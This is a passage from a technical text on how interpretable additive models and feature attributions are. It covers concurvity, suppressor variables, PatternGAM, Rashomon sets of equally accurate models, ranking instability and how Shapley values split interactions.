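When features are strongly dependent, the additive imitation isn't unique either. In the data on square fields, width² − length² is always zero, so we can add any multiple of it to the model without changing a prediction. Adding ten times this difference gives 10.5 × width² − 9.5 × length². The new formula still predicts the area of every square field exactly, but its curve for length suggests that longer fields are smaller.

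This kind of dependence is concurvity, a term that Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, trace to a 1989 paper by Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani. Their definition covers the perfect case. There must be a constant c₀ and functions g₁, …, gₚ of the kind that the model can use, not all zero, such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. The raw features need not be correlated. If x₁ is normal with mean 0 and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, yet |x₁| − x₂ is zero in every case. Zhang and colleagues use an approximate version, in which some function of one feature is close to a sum of functions of the others. Shifting a multiple of that function from one curve to the others then changes the predictions only slightly.

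Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the error in an additive model's separate effects. Their models add a neural network's output for an image, such as a brain scan, to the effects of known characteristics such as age and sex. Let ρ be the highest possible correlation between any function of the image and any function of those characteristics. If the true relationship is additive and ρ is below 1, the mean squared error in the estimated image effect is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's prediction error, excluding unavoidable noise. For two jointly normal features, ρ is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation. The factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99, so a model can predict very well while its separate effects are far off.

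Flexible models can have this problem even when the features are independent. A large neural network can fit its training data so closely that a function of one feature matches a function of another at every training point. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this empirical concurvity. More data can reduce it, but no amount of data removes perfect dependence in the population.

Leaving out one of the correlated features doesn't help, because the model then attributes part of its effect to the remaining one. Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Men have higher rates of misuse for social reasons, and a network can often infer sex from a scan. Without a separate term for sex, the network assigns a higher probability of misuse to any brain that looks male, even one with no changes related to misuse. In their theorem, the fitted image effect equals the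 true image effect plus the part of the omitted effect that the image can predict.

### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues tried to remove concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the usual measure of error, equal to a chosen strength λ times

R = the average, over all pairs of features, of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|.

R ranges from 0, when no two curves' contributions are correlated, to 1. When R is 0, the fitted curves cannot have perfect concurvity, for the same reason that perpendicular vectors cannot be multiples of each other.

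Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models from 40 random starting points on data where the outcome equalled x₁. They varied the correlation between x₁ and an irrelevant feature, x₂. When the two features were identical, unpenalised models used both, while penalised models used one or the other about equally often. At a correlation of 0.9, penalised models used x₁ more often than x₂. The penalty had little effect when the features were independent.

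The penalty's benefit is clearer in a forecasting test. Siems and colleagues generated a series with a daily and a weekly cycle and fitted it with NeuralProphet, a program that adds up such cycles. With many adjustable waves, the program fitted the series closely, but its daily and weekly components contained rapid swings that cancelled each other, and the two components had a correlation of −0.64. The penalty reduced the correlation to almost zero, and the error remained tiny.

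On Californian house prices, the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05 and increased the typical prediction error from about $58,000 to $64,000. The contributions of population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other without the penalty, but were small with it. The curve for median income, which is nearly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. The curves fitted with the penalty are easier to read, but the experiment could not show whether they are closer to the true effects on house prices, which nobody knows.

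Zhang and colleagues object that curves can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Their example is

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

where the features are normal with a correlation of 0.9. As written, the single-feature terms slope downwards. But min(x₁, x₂) is the average of the two features minus half the distance between them, so the whole function equals 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|. The distance is usually small when the features are strongly correlated. Two lines that rise with a slope of 0.4 therefore explain 97 per cent of the variance, compared with 64 per cent if the features were independent. An additive model that predicts well here will show two rising curves and give no sign that the lower feature limits the output.

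When Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on this function with increasingly strong penalties, the correlation between the curves fell, but the curves still depended on each other non-linearly, so each feature's separate contribution remained hard to identify. The penalty did not remove this dependence because correlation measures only linear association. For example, x₁ and x₂² are uncorrelated in these data, although knowing x₁ reveals a lot about x₂². Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects non-linear dependence. Siems and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a test with x₁ and |x₁|. The penalty reduced the correlation between the curves from 0.92 to −0.03, yet the second curve's contribution still roughly followed the absolute value of the first's.

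A second objection is that the true effects may themselves be correlated, and a stronger penalty would not address this. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the correct curves also have a correlation of 0.9, and a strict penalty rules them out. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a prediction is uncorrelated with every function of a characteristic such as age. It is then always at least as close to the image effect without its age-related part as it is to the full image effect. The removed part may matter, since age-related changes in the brain can affect the risk of disease. The penalty is therefore a rule for choosing among explanations, and it sometimes excludes the correct one.

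### Suppressor variables

An additive model can have a unique and accurate set of curves, with no hidden interaction, and still mislead readers about its features. Suppose we want to predict a signal s from two sensors. The first records the signal plus independent noise, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the noise, x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights on the two sensors are equal in size, although the second sensor on its own carries no information about the signal.

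Psychologists and statisticians have discussed features like x₂, called suppressor variables, since the 1940s. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses one to dispute the common view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In its example, the two features have correlated noise, and the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the noise correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the suppressor has much less noise than the informative feature, its weight can be many times larger.

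Haufe and colleagues also describe a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the model has to subtract an age-dependent baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 120 at age 40 and 135 at age 70. A reading of 135 is then high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. An additive model can make this adjustment with a rising curve for blood pressure and a falling curve for age. A doctor who reads the age curve alone would conclude that older people are at lower risk, although the disease is equally common at every age in these data.

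Suppressors can also take part in interactions. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the label depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the noise and multiplies the signals. A common method explains a prediction by approximating the model with a linear formula near that input. The slope of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so unless the two signals are equal, the explanation gives weight to a feature that contains only noise.

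### PatternGAM

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for importance scores, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance to a feature only when the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods lack it, including gradients, permutation importance, common versions of SHAP, and the usual way of reading a GAM's curves.

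A remedy for linear models, available since 2014, is to calculate a feature's activation pattern instead of reading its weight. The pattern is the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the sensor example, the output is s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that, in a two-feature classification problem, a suppressor's pattern is zero but its permutation importance is nonzero.

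Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend this idea to GAMs in a method called PatternGAM. The direct extension replaces the feature with its curve and calculates

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ)),

where g(ŷ) is the model's output on the link scale, such as the log-odds. Because curves can have any scale, these numbers are hard to interpret. PatternGAM therefore takes each curve separately, uses it as the only input to a logistic regression, and replaces it with bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ, where bᵢ and dᵢ are the fitted coefficients. A suppressor's curve doesn't help to predict the outcome by itself, so its bᵢ is zero and the new curve is flat.

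Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial image-classification problems in which the informative pixels are known. They scored each explanation by how far its importance would have to move across the image to match the correct pixels, without penalising it for missing some of them. PatternGAM scored significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of a GAM. This is evidence that it highlights fewer irrelevant pixels, but not that it finds all the relevant ones.

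They also applied PatternGAM to the COMPAS data and to MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database described earlier. Their slides on the mortality model, in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), identify three kinds of feature that ordinary curves would misrepresent. Some features are uninformative about death, but the model uses them as suppressors. Others predict death on their own but have almost no role in the full model, because other features supply the same information. The most deceptive are somewhat informative, but the model uses them in the opposite direction to their own association with death.

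A drawback of PatternGAM is that the new curves no longer add up to the model's prediction. In the sensor example, they would show a rising line for x₁ and a flat one for x₂, and no sum of the two can recover the signal. The association property also causes problems with interactions. In the game that pays when two fair coins match, each coin alone is unrelated to the prize, so a method that applies the property to one feature at a time must give both coins zero importance. Clark and colleagues treat two-feature interactions separately, partly for this reason, but a reader who sees only the single-feature results would miss both the coins and the suppressors.

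### Whether a suppressor's importance is false

Calling a suppressor's importance false may seem odd, since the model in the sensor example uses x₂. If the signal and noise have equal variance, a model with only x₁ can explain half the variance of the signal, while x₁ − x₂ explains all of it. An engineer who removed the second sensor because PatternGAM gave it a flat curve would make the predictions much worse. The original weight, rather than the flat curve, correctly shows that the model needs this sensor.

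But a researcher looking for features related to a disease would waste time on a suppressor, and changing one would not make a patient healthier. Even the claim that the output depends on x₂ is ambiguous. Entering a higher value for x₂ while leaving x₁ alone lowers the output, but if the noise itself increases, both readings rise together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer at once, because they want to know different things. On this view, the usual GAM curve correctly describes the formula, but it is a mistake to read it as showing how a feature relates to the outcome.

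The distinction matters in practice when the feature is a protected characteristic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employer's written test measures skill but gives non-native speakers 10 points too few. A model that adds 10 points for non-native speakers removes this bias. Its explanation shows that it uses language background, and a regulator might object. But if the employer deleted the feature, non-native speakers would score 10 points lower than equally skilled native speakers. If the test were fair, however, the same 10 points would be favouritism. The model's formula is identical in both cases, so the regulator has to find out whether the test is biased.

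## Equally accurate additive models that give different accounts

When features are correlated, a training program can often shrink one curve and adjust another to compensate, with almost no loss of accuracy. The program returns only one model, and its plots don't show the alternatives. One analyst at a lender might see a steep curve for income and a flat one for debt, while a colleague using other software on the same data sees the reverse, even though both models predict equally well.

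The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class that predicts almost as well as the best one. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define it as all models f for which

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L(f*),

where L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), f* is the best model in the class, and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

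Correlation between features enlarges the set of models with nearly the same accuracy. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the features have variance 1 and correlation r. The best weights are 1 and 1. Changing them to 1 + d and 1 − d raises the mean squared error by 2(1 − r)d². If we tolerate 5 per cent more error, d can be at most 0.16 when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, d can be as large as 0.5, so the set includes models with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and of 0.5 and 1.5. At 0.99, it includes a model with weights of 2.58 and −0.58, and a reader of that model would think x₂ lowers the outcome.

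Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos* that, with squared error, the Rashomon set of additive models built from a fixed set of basis curves is also an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. It is longest in the directions where changes to different curves nearly cancel, and concurvity creates such directions.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) therefore proposes reporting a range for each feature, from the least that any accurate model relies on it to the most. If age and wealth are correlated and both predict promotion at work, one accurate model may rely on age and another on wealth, so both ranges will be wide. Accurate models can also make different predictions for the same person. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even models with identical predictions can give conflicting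 importance to the same features.

### A simulation with two good answers

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation that Kovács published in 2022. It has seven features. The first three are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rest depend on them:

X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + e
X₅ = X₃² + e
X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + e
X₇ = X₁X₂ + e
Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

Each e is separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for Y contains only X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is almost equal to X₃², so a model can use X₃⁶ in place of X₅³. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on three sets of features, with five random seeds per set.

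| Features in the model | Root-mean-square error on test data (± standard deviation over seeds) |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

The errors of the two smaller models differ by 0.011, about as much as the error varies between seeds. Better training would hardly help separate them, because replacing X₅³ with X₃⁶ adds only about 0.0025 to a mean squared error that cannot fall below 0.25. An analyst who chose by accuracy would not pick the right three features either, since the model with all seven had the lowest error. The choice still matters to anyone who wants to act on the model, because changing X₅ directly would change Y, but the model with X₃ would predict no change.

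### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares nine kinds of GAM trained on ten real datasets from finance, retail, medicine and criminal justice. The datasets had 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features. Four of the algorithms used boosted trees: the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a sparse variant called EBM-BF, and two versions of XGBoost limited to one split per tree. Another fitted smooth curves called splines, and FLAM fitted step functions with a penalty on jumps. The other three were logistic regression and two variants that first sort each feature's values into bins.

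The leading algorithms differed too little in accuracy to give much reason to prefer one. On the scale used earlier for the pneumonia models, EBM and XGBoost averaged 0.866, splines 0.865 and FLAM 0.864.

The models' plots differed much more than their scores. On the COMPAS data, which covered 6,172 defendants and six features, EBM-BF scored 0.745, splines 0.743 and FLAM 0.742, and each score varied by about 0.015 or more between runs. EBM-BF's plot showed no effect of race on re-offending, while the other two showed a clear effect. For length of stay, FLAM's curve was flat and the spline rose steeply. An auditor could therefore have reported either that race mattered or that it did not, depending on which of the three they used.

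Some of these differences come from the kinds of curve each algorithm tends to produce. Chang and colleagues kept the features of real datasets but generated new outcomes from a known GAM, so that they could compare the fitted curves with the true ones. An algorithm usually recovered the curves best when it had also generated the outcomes. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models produced abrupt changes near 175 and 225. This weakens the paper's conclusion that dips near 175, 200 and 225 in the real intensive-care data were the effect of doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

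### A dense and a sparse boosting machine

EBM and EBM-BF differ mainly in the order of training. EBM adds trees to each feature in rotation, so every feature can help explain the remaining error. EBM-BF always adds the next tree to the feature that reduces the error most, so a weak feature's curve may stay almost flat if stronger, correlated features supply the same information. On the COMPAS data, EBM showed effects of race and sex, and EBM-BF showed almost none.

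Chang and colleagues then compared the models' losses for each racial group. They also retrained EBM without race. The percentages give the change in loss relative to the full EBM.

| Group | Defendants | EBM-BF | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
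| Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% |

They conclude that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. This is plausible because a feature that matters only for 31 people out of 6,172 barely affects the overall loss, so a program that always chooses the feature that reduces the loss most may never use it. But these figures are weak evidence, because a test set with 15 per cent of the data would contain about five of the 31 Asian defendants, and EBM-BF did better than EBM for Native Americans.

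A second dataset, taken from the 1994 US census and used to predict income, has larger minority groups. Removing race from EBM raised the loss by 0.15 per cent overall, but by 5.61 per cent for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. EBM-BF's loss was 19 per cent higher than EBM's for the 271 people classed as "other" and 5.27 per cent higher overall, so the two models were not equally accurate by this measure.

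### How other features can carry the effect of race

A model's scores can be related to race even when its curve for race is flat. Suppose, as an invented example, that two racial groups are the same size, and so are two districts. Four-fifths of group A live in the northern district and four-fifths of group B in the southern one. The correct risk score is 0.4 higher for group A, and the district itself has no effect.

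If a model has no race effect, its best substitute is to add 0.32 for people in the north and 0.08 for people in the south. Group A's average score is then 0.27 and group B's is 0.13. The plot for race is flat, but more than a third of the original gap remains and now appears in the plot for district. The model also adds 0.32 to the score of a group B member in the north, when it should add nothing.

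Chang and colleagues prefer dense models because a visible effect at least prompts someone to investigate. But a dense model may show an effect that does not exist, because it tends to split an effect among features that carry the same information. If district were the real cause in this example, a dense model could still show an effect of race. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge which model is closer to the causal truth.

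### Why no ranking of collinear features has every desirable property

People often reduce a model to a ranking of its features. For an additive model, they can rank features by the average size of each curve's contribution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on such rankings when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and carry overlapping information. They define three properties:

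- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a collinear group, some model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second.

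Suppose a ranking of the two features, j and k, has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must place one of them higher, say j. Because it is stable, it also places j higher for the model in which k is more important. But because it is faithful, it must place k higher for that model, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had placed k higher, the same argument would apply to the model in which j is more important.

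The argument is short because its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The assumption clearly holds when two features are interchangeable. In the earlier example, swapping the weights of 1.5 and 0.5 gives a model with the same expected error. Caraker and colleagues prove this for any class of models that allows such swaps, provided that exchanging the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

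When one feature really matters more than another, all good models may rank the two in the same order, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Their experiments leave it unclear how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, one experiment found no reversals once the true effects differed by 0.2 (1.1 against 0.9), but another found a reversal rate of 40 per cent at a difference of 0.5.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property, but their quantitative results need further axioms. For boosted trees, they predict that the feature the first tree uses will be more important than a feature correlated with it by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This assumes that importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, and that these split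 counts follow a particular formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The Lean check confirms that the prediction follows from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether the axioms describe real training.

### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different random seeds, and ranked the features by the average size of their Shapley values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models ranked the two in the less common order. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

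A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, whether or not either feature matters much, so datasets with many features have many chances to qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. They give the chance of detecting a pair at the threshold as 32 per cent in one passage and about 60 per cent in another. Their detailed table gives the first figure for a pair whose true rate is 10 per cent and the second for one whose true rate is 15 per cent.

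Errors also occur in the other direction. According to the same table, a pair with a true rate of only 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 independent pairs like this, at least one would cross it 79 per cent of the time. The survey shows that reversals are common, but 68 per cent is not a reliable lower bound.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models independently and averaging their importance scores, a method they call DASH. In simulations with correlated features, the reversal rate was 16 to 19 per cent for single models and 3 to 4 per cent for averages of 25 models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that DASH raised a stability score from 0.34 to 0.93 on breast-cancer data. Each tree in a boosted model corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a feature that gains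 an early lead tends to keep it. Different features lead in different models, and averaging evens out these differences.

Averaging 25 models takes 25 times as much training, and sometimes more. Two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in the ranking in 48 per cent of single models and in about 30 per cent of averages of 25. An averaged ranking also may not match the model that an organisation uses. If a lender declines an applicant using one model, the average over 25 others may give the wrong reason for that decision.

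Additive models avoid this last problem, because averaging their curves produces another additive model, which the lender can use. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that an EBM's final curves are already averages over models trained on different subsamples. But averaging within one algorithm does not settle disagreements between algorithms. Chang and colleagues averaged both EBM and EBM-BF over 100 subsamples, and the two still differed on race. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to measure the uncertainty of EBM curves without refitting the model many times. The resulting error bars can show how much one procedure's curves would vary with new data, but not what a different procedure would find.

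Averaging can also hide a good model that differs from the rest. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on data in which two features had equal effects. Four networks gave the second feature more importance, but the other, which was the second most accurate of the five, gave more to the first. The average scores were 3.90 for the first feature and 4.65 for the second, a difference absent from the process that generated the data.

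### Reporting ties or the whole set

Laberge and colleagues report only what all good models agree on. If two good models order a pair of features differently, the explanation leaves that pair unordered. They applied this method to additive models of house prices, after removing features so that no two were strongly correlated. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model attributed a clear reduction in price to the lack of a garage. The good models did not all agree that this effect was negative, so the explanation omitted it. The resulting explanations are incomplete, and they contain fewer statements as the error tolerance for counting a model as good grows. No tolerance is objectively correct, so they chose one from a graph of this trade-off.

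A third response is to give experts the whole set of good models, which Zhang and colleagues consider the best compromise at present. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximate this set with ellipsoids that a computer can search quickly. In one intensive-care model, the curve for a measure of blood oxygen had a sharp dip near 330. They sampled 10,000 good models and found that 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward one. They suggest the jump is unreliable because only about 0.01 per cent of the data lie in that range.

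Chang and colleagues had found a drop at 332 in the same database and explained it differently. They said that healthier patients often had no measurement and that someone had filled in the average value, 332. That would put many patients at this value, so the two explanations do not fit the same data, though the teams may have prepared the data differently. Comparing good models can reveal that a jump is uncertain, but finding its cause requires knowing how the hospital recorded its data.

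Showing the whole set of good models removes the single answer that made additive models attractive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains too many combinations of curves for a person to take in easily, so their software lets users request a curve and returns the closest good model. In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped upward near 60, and the software found a good model in which the curve never rises. Two requests to remove the jump in more specific ways fell outside the approximated set, and the closest good models kept a small jump. A doctor can use this software to correct an implausible curve without losing much accuracy, but a developer could also use it to choose a flattering one.

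## What happens to an interaction when each feature gets one score

An additive model's curves cover every input, whereas a feature attribution gives only one number per feature for a single prediction. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised their use in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output, whether or not the model is additive. Any contribution from an interaction therefore has to go into the scores of individual features.

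### How the formula divides an interaction

Calculating Shapley values requires a value function v(S), which gives the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in expected output when we add feature i to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is therefore the average change over all orders.

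For the function x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), with independent features that have mean zero, the expected output is 0 if we know at most one feature and 6 if we know both. Whichever feature we learn first adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 3.

The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ also returns 6 at this point, with the same scores of 3 and 3, but the two functions respond differently to changes in the inputs.

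| Change to the input | Output of x₁x₂ | Output of 1.5x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Set x₁ to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the output were a penalty on a loan application. An applicant who saw two scores of 3 would expect fixing one problem to remove half the penalty. This is correct for the sum, but for the product, fixing either problem would remove the whole penalty.

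### Which models the scores describe exactly

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the equal split is general. A value function divides the model's output into terms for single features, pairs and larger groups, much as the functional ANOVA does. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …,

where the sums cover all the pairs, triples and larger groups that include i. A pair's term enters the expected output only when we know both features, so the feature that comes later in the order receives all of it. Each feature comes later in half of the orders. In a group of three, each comes last in a third of them.

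If the model has no interactions, only fᵢ remains, and the scores reproduce each shape function exactly, apart from a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model of commuting data. When they plotted one feature's SHAP scores for many people, the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

When features interact, very different functions can have the same scores, as the product and the sum do. A feature can even have a score of zero although the output depends on it. Consider x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁, again at (2, 3) with independent, zero-mean features. The main effect of x₁ is −3 and its half of the interaction is +3, so its score is 0. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0.

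Scores for many inputs are more informative than scores for one. In an additive model, two people of the same age get the same score for age. If their scores for age differ, the model must contain an interaction, at least when the value function is the interventional kind described next. A person who receives an explanation of only one decision cannot make this comparison.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

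The scores also depend on how we fill in values for the features we treat as unknown. An interventional value function draws these values from the data without regard to the known features, while an observational one draws them only from cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

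The next table shows the difference at (2, 3) for jointly normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

| Model | Value function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Interventional | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ | Observational | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| x₁x₂ | Interventional | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| x₁x₂ | Observational | 1.5 | 4 |

The model in the top two rows does not use x₂, yet the observational method gives x₂ more than a third of the total. If we know only that x₂ is 3, we expect x₁ to be 1.5. The method credits that 1.5 to x₂ when x₂ comes first, which happens in half of the orders.

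Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem reflects this difference. Interventional scores recover an additive model even when its features are strongly dependent, whereas observational scores need independent features. In the example, the observational method splits the model x₁ into a main effect of x₁, a main effect of 0.5x₂ and a pair term of −0.5x₂, which only corrects for double counting. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) call such a term a redundant interaction. They call an interaction synergistic when the features jointly add something new.

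Interventional scores have a different weakness. Calculating them requires running the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a 25-year-old with a 40-year credit history. Training does little to constrain the model's outputs for such combinations, and a dishonest developer can exploit this to manipulate the scores.

Which method is better depends on the question. Finding out whether a lender's formula uses age requires the interventional version, because the observational one can give age a score merely for being correlated with income. The observational version is the one to use for learning what an applicant's age implies about the expected prediction. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, since readers can't infer them from a table of scores alone.

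### Scores for pairs and larger groups

One remedy is to give interactions their own scores. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a score to every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d, the total number of features, they are the full set of terms. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the 2-Shapley values are 0 for each feature and 6 for the pair, which correctly attributes the whole output to the interaction.

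But if groups are limited to two features, the same problem remains for larger groups. The table shows several explanations of x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3), where the output is 6. The features are again independent with mean zero. The Shapley–Taylor index is an alternative way to score groups.

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | none | none |
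| 2-Shapley values | −1 | 3 | none |
| Shapley–Taylor index up to pairs | 0 | 2 | none |
| 3-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 6 |

No feature lowers the output here, and no pair has an effect of its own. The 2-Shapley values still show three negative features and three positive pairs, because the index spreads the three-way term across them. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these indices, and a third called Faith-Shap, agree and are exact if the model has no interactions above the chosen limit. With an observational value function, the features must also be independent. If the model does have interactions above the limit, each index spreads them across the lower-order terms by its own rule.

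Raising the limit soon becomes impractical. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all, and the full calculation needs the expected output for every subset, which has to be estimated from samples. Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely estimate a three-way interaction that was the only term in an artificial checkerboard function. They could detect a seven-way version but not measure it well with a reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the method also reported lower-order effects that did not exist.

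In tests of how much real classifiers rely on interactions, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar training cases, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a plain additive model. Some of the interactions in an opaque model may therefore contribute nothing to its accuracy.

Enouen and Liu train an additive model whose terms give the Shapley values. During training, they repeatedly hide a random set of features and add up only the terms whose features all remain visible. They train this sum to match the opaque model's expected output given the visible features. A feature's score is then its own term plus an equal share of each group term that includes it, so computing the scores takes only one run of the additive model. In synthetic tests with ten features, this approximated the true scores better than FastSHAP, an earlier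 method that trains a network to predict them.

They also prove that Shapley values are a sufficient explanation only when the model has no interactions, including redundant ones. From this they derive a practical check. If a GAM trained on the same data is as accurate as the opaque model, they say, SHAP can generally be trusted. The bike-rental data fails this check, because a neural network left 6.6 per cent of the variance unexplained and a GAM left 17.4 per cent. A GAM with a few interactions left 6.2 per cent. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network was right 65 per cent of the time. A version that added up separate contributions from small patches was right 33 per cent of the time, and one that allowed interactions within blocks of nine patches was right 47 per cent of the time.

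A large gap in accuracy is good evidence that the opaque model uses interactions, although Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better-designed additive image model might narrow it. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, an additive model can explain 99 per cent of the variance of their pure product, as shown earlier. A network that multiplied the two features would then show only a small gap, and its scores would not reveal the multiplication.

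### Importance across a whole dataset

Other scores measure how useful a feature is across all cases instead of explaining one prediction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) starts from the predictive power of a set of features, which is how much of the outcome's variance the best possible predictor can explain using only that set. A common importance score, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is the predictive power lost when we remove one feature and retrain.

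For two features, they fit the best additive model g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) and call the remainder h. They then prove that

v(1, 2) = v(1) + v(2) + Var(h) − D,

where v now stands for predictive power and

D = Var(E[g₁ | x₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | x₁]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂).

The first two terms on the right of the top formula are the features' standalone contributions. Var(h) is the interaction's contribution. D is the effect of dependence, and its first two terms measure how well each feature predicts the other's curve. The formula also works for two groups of features.

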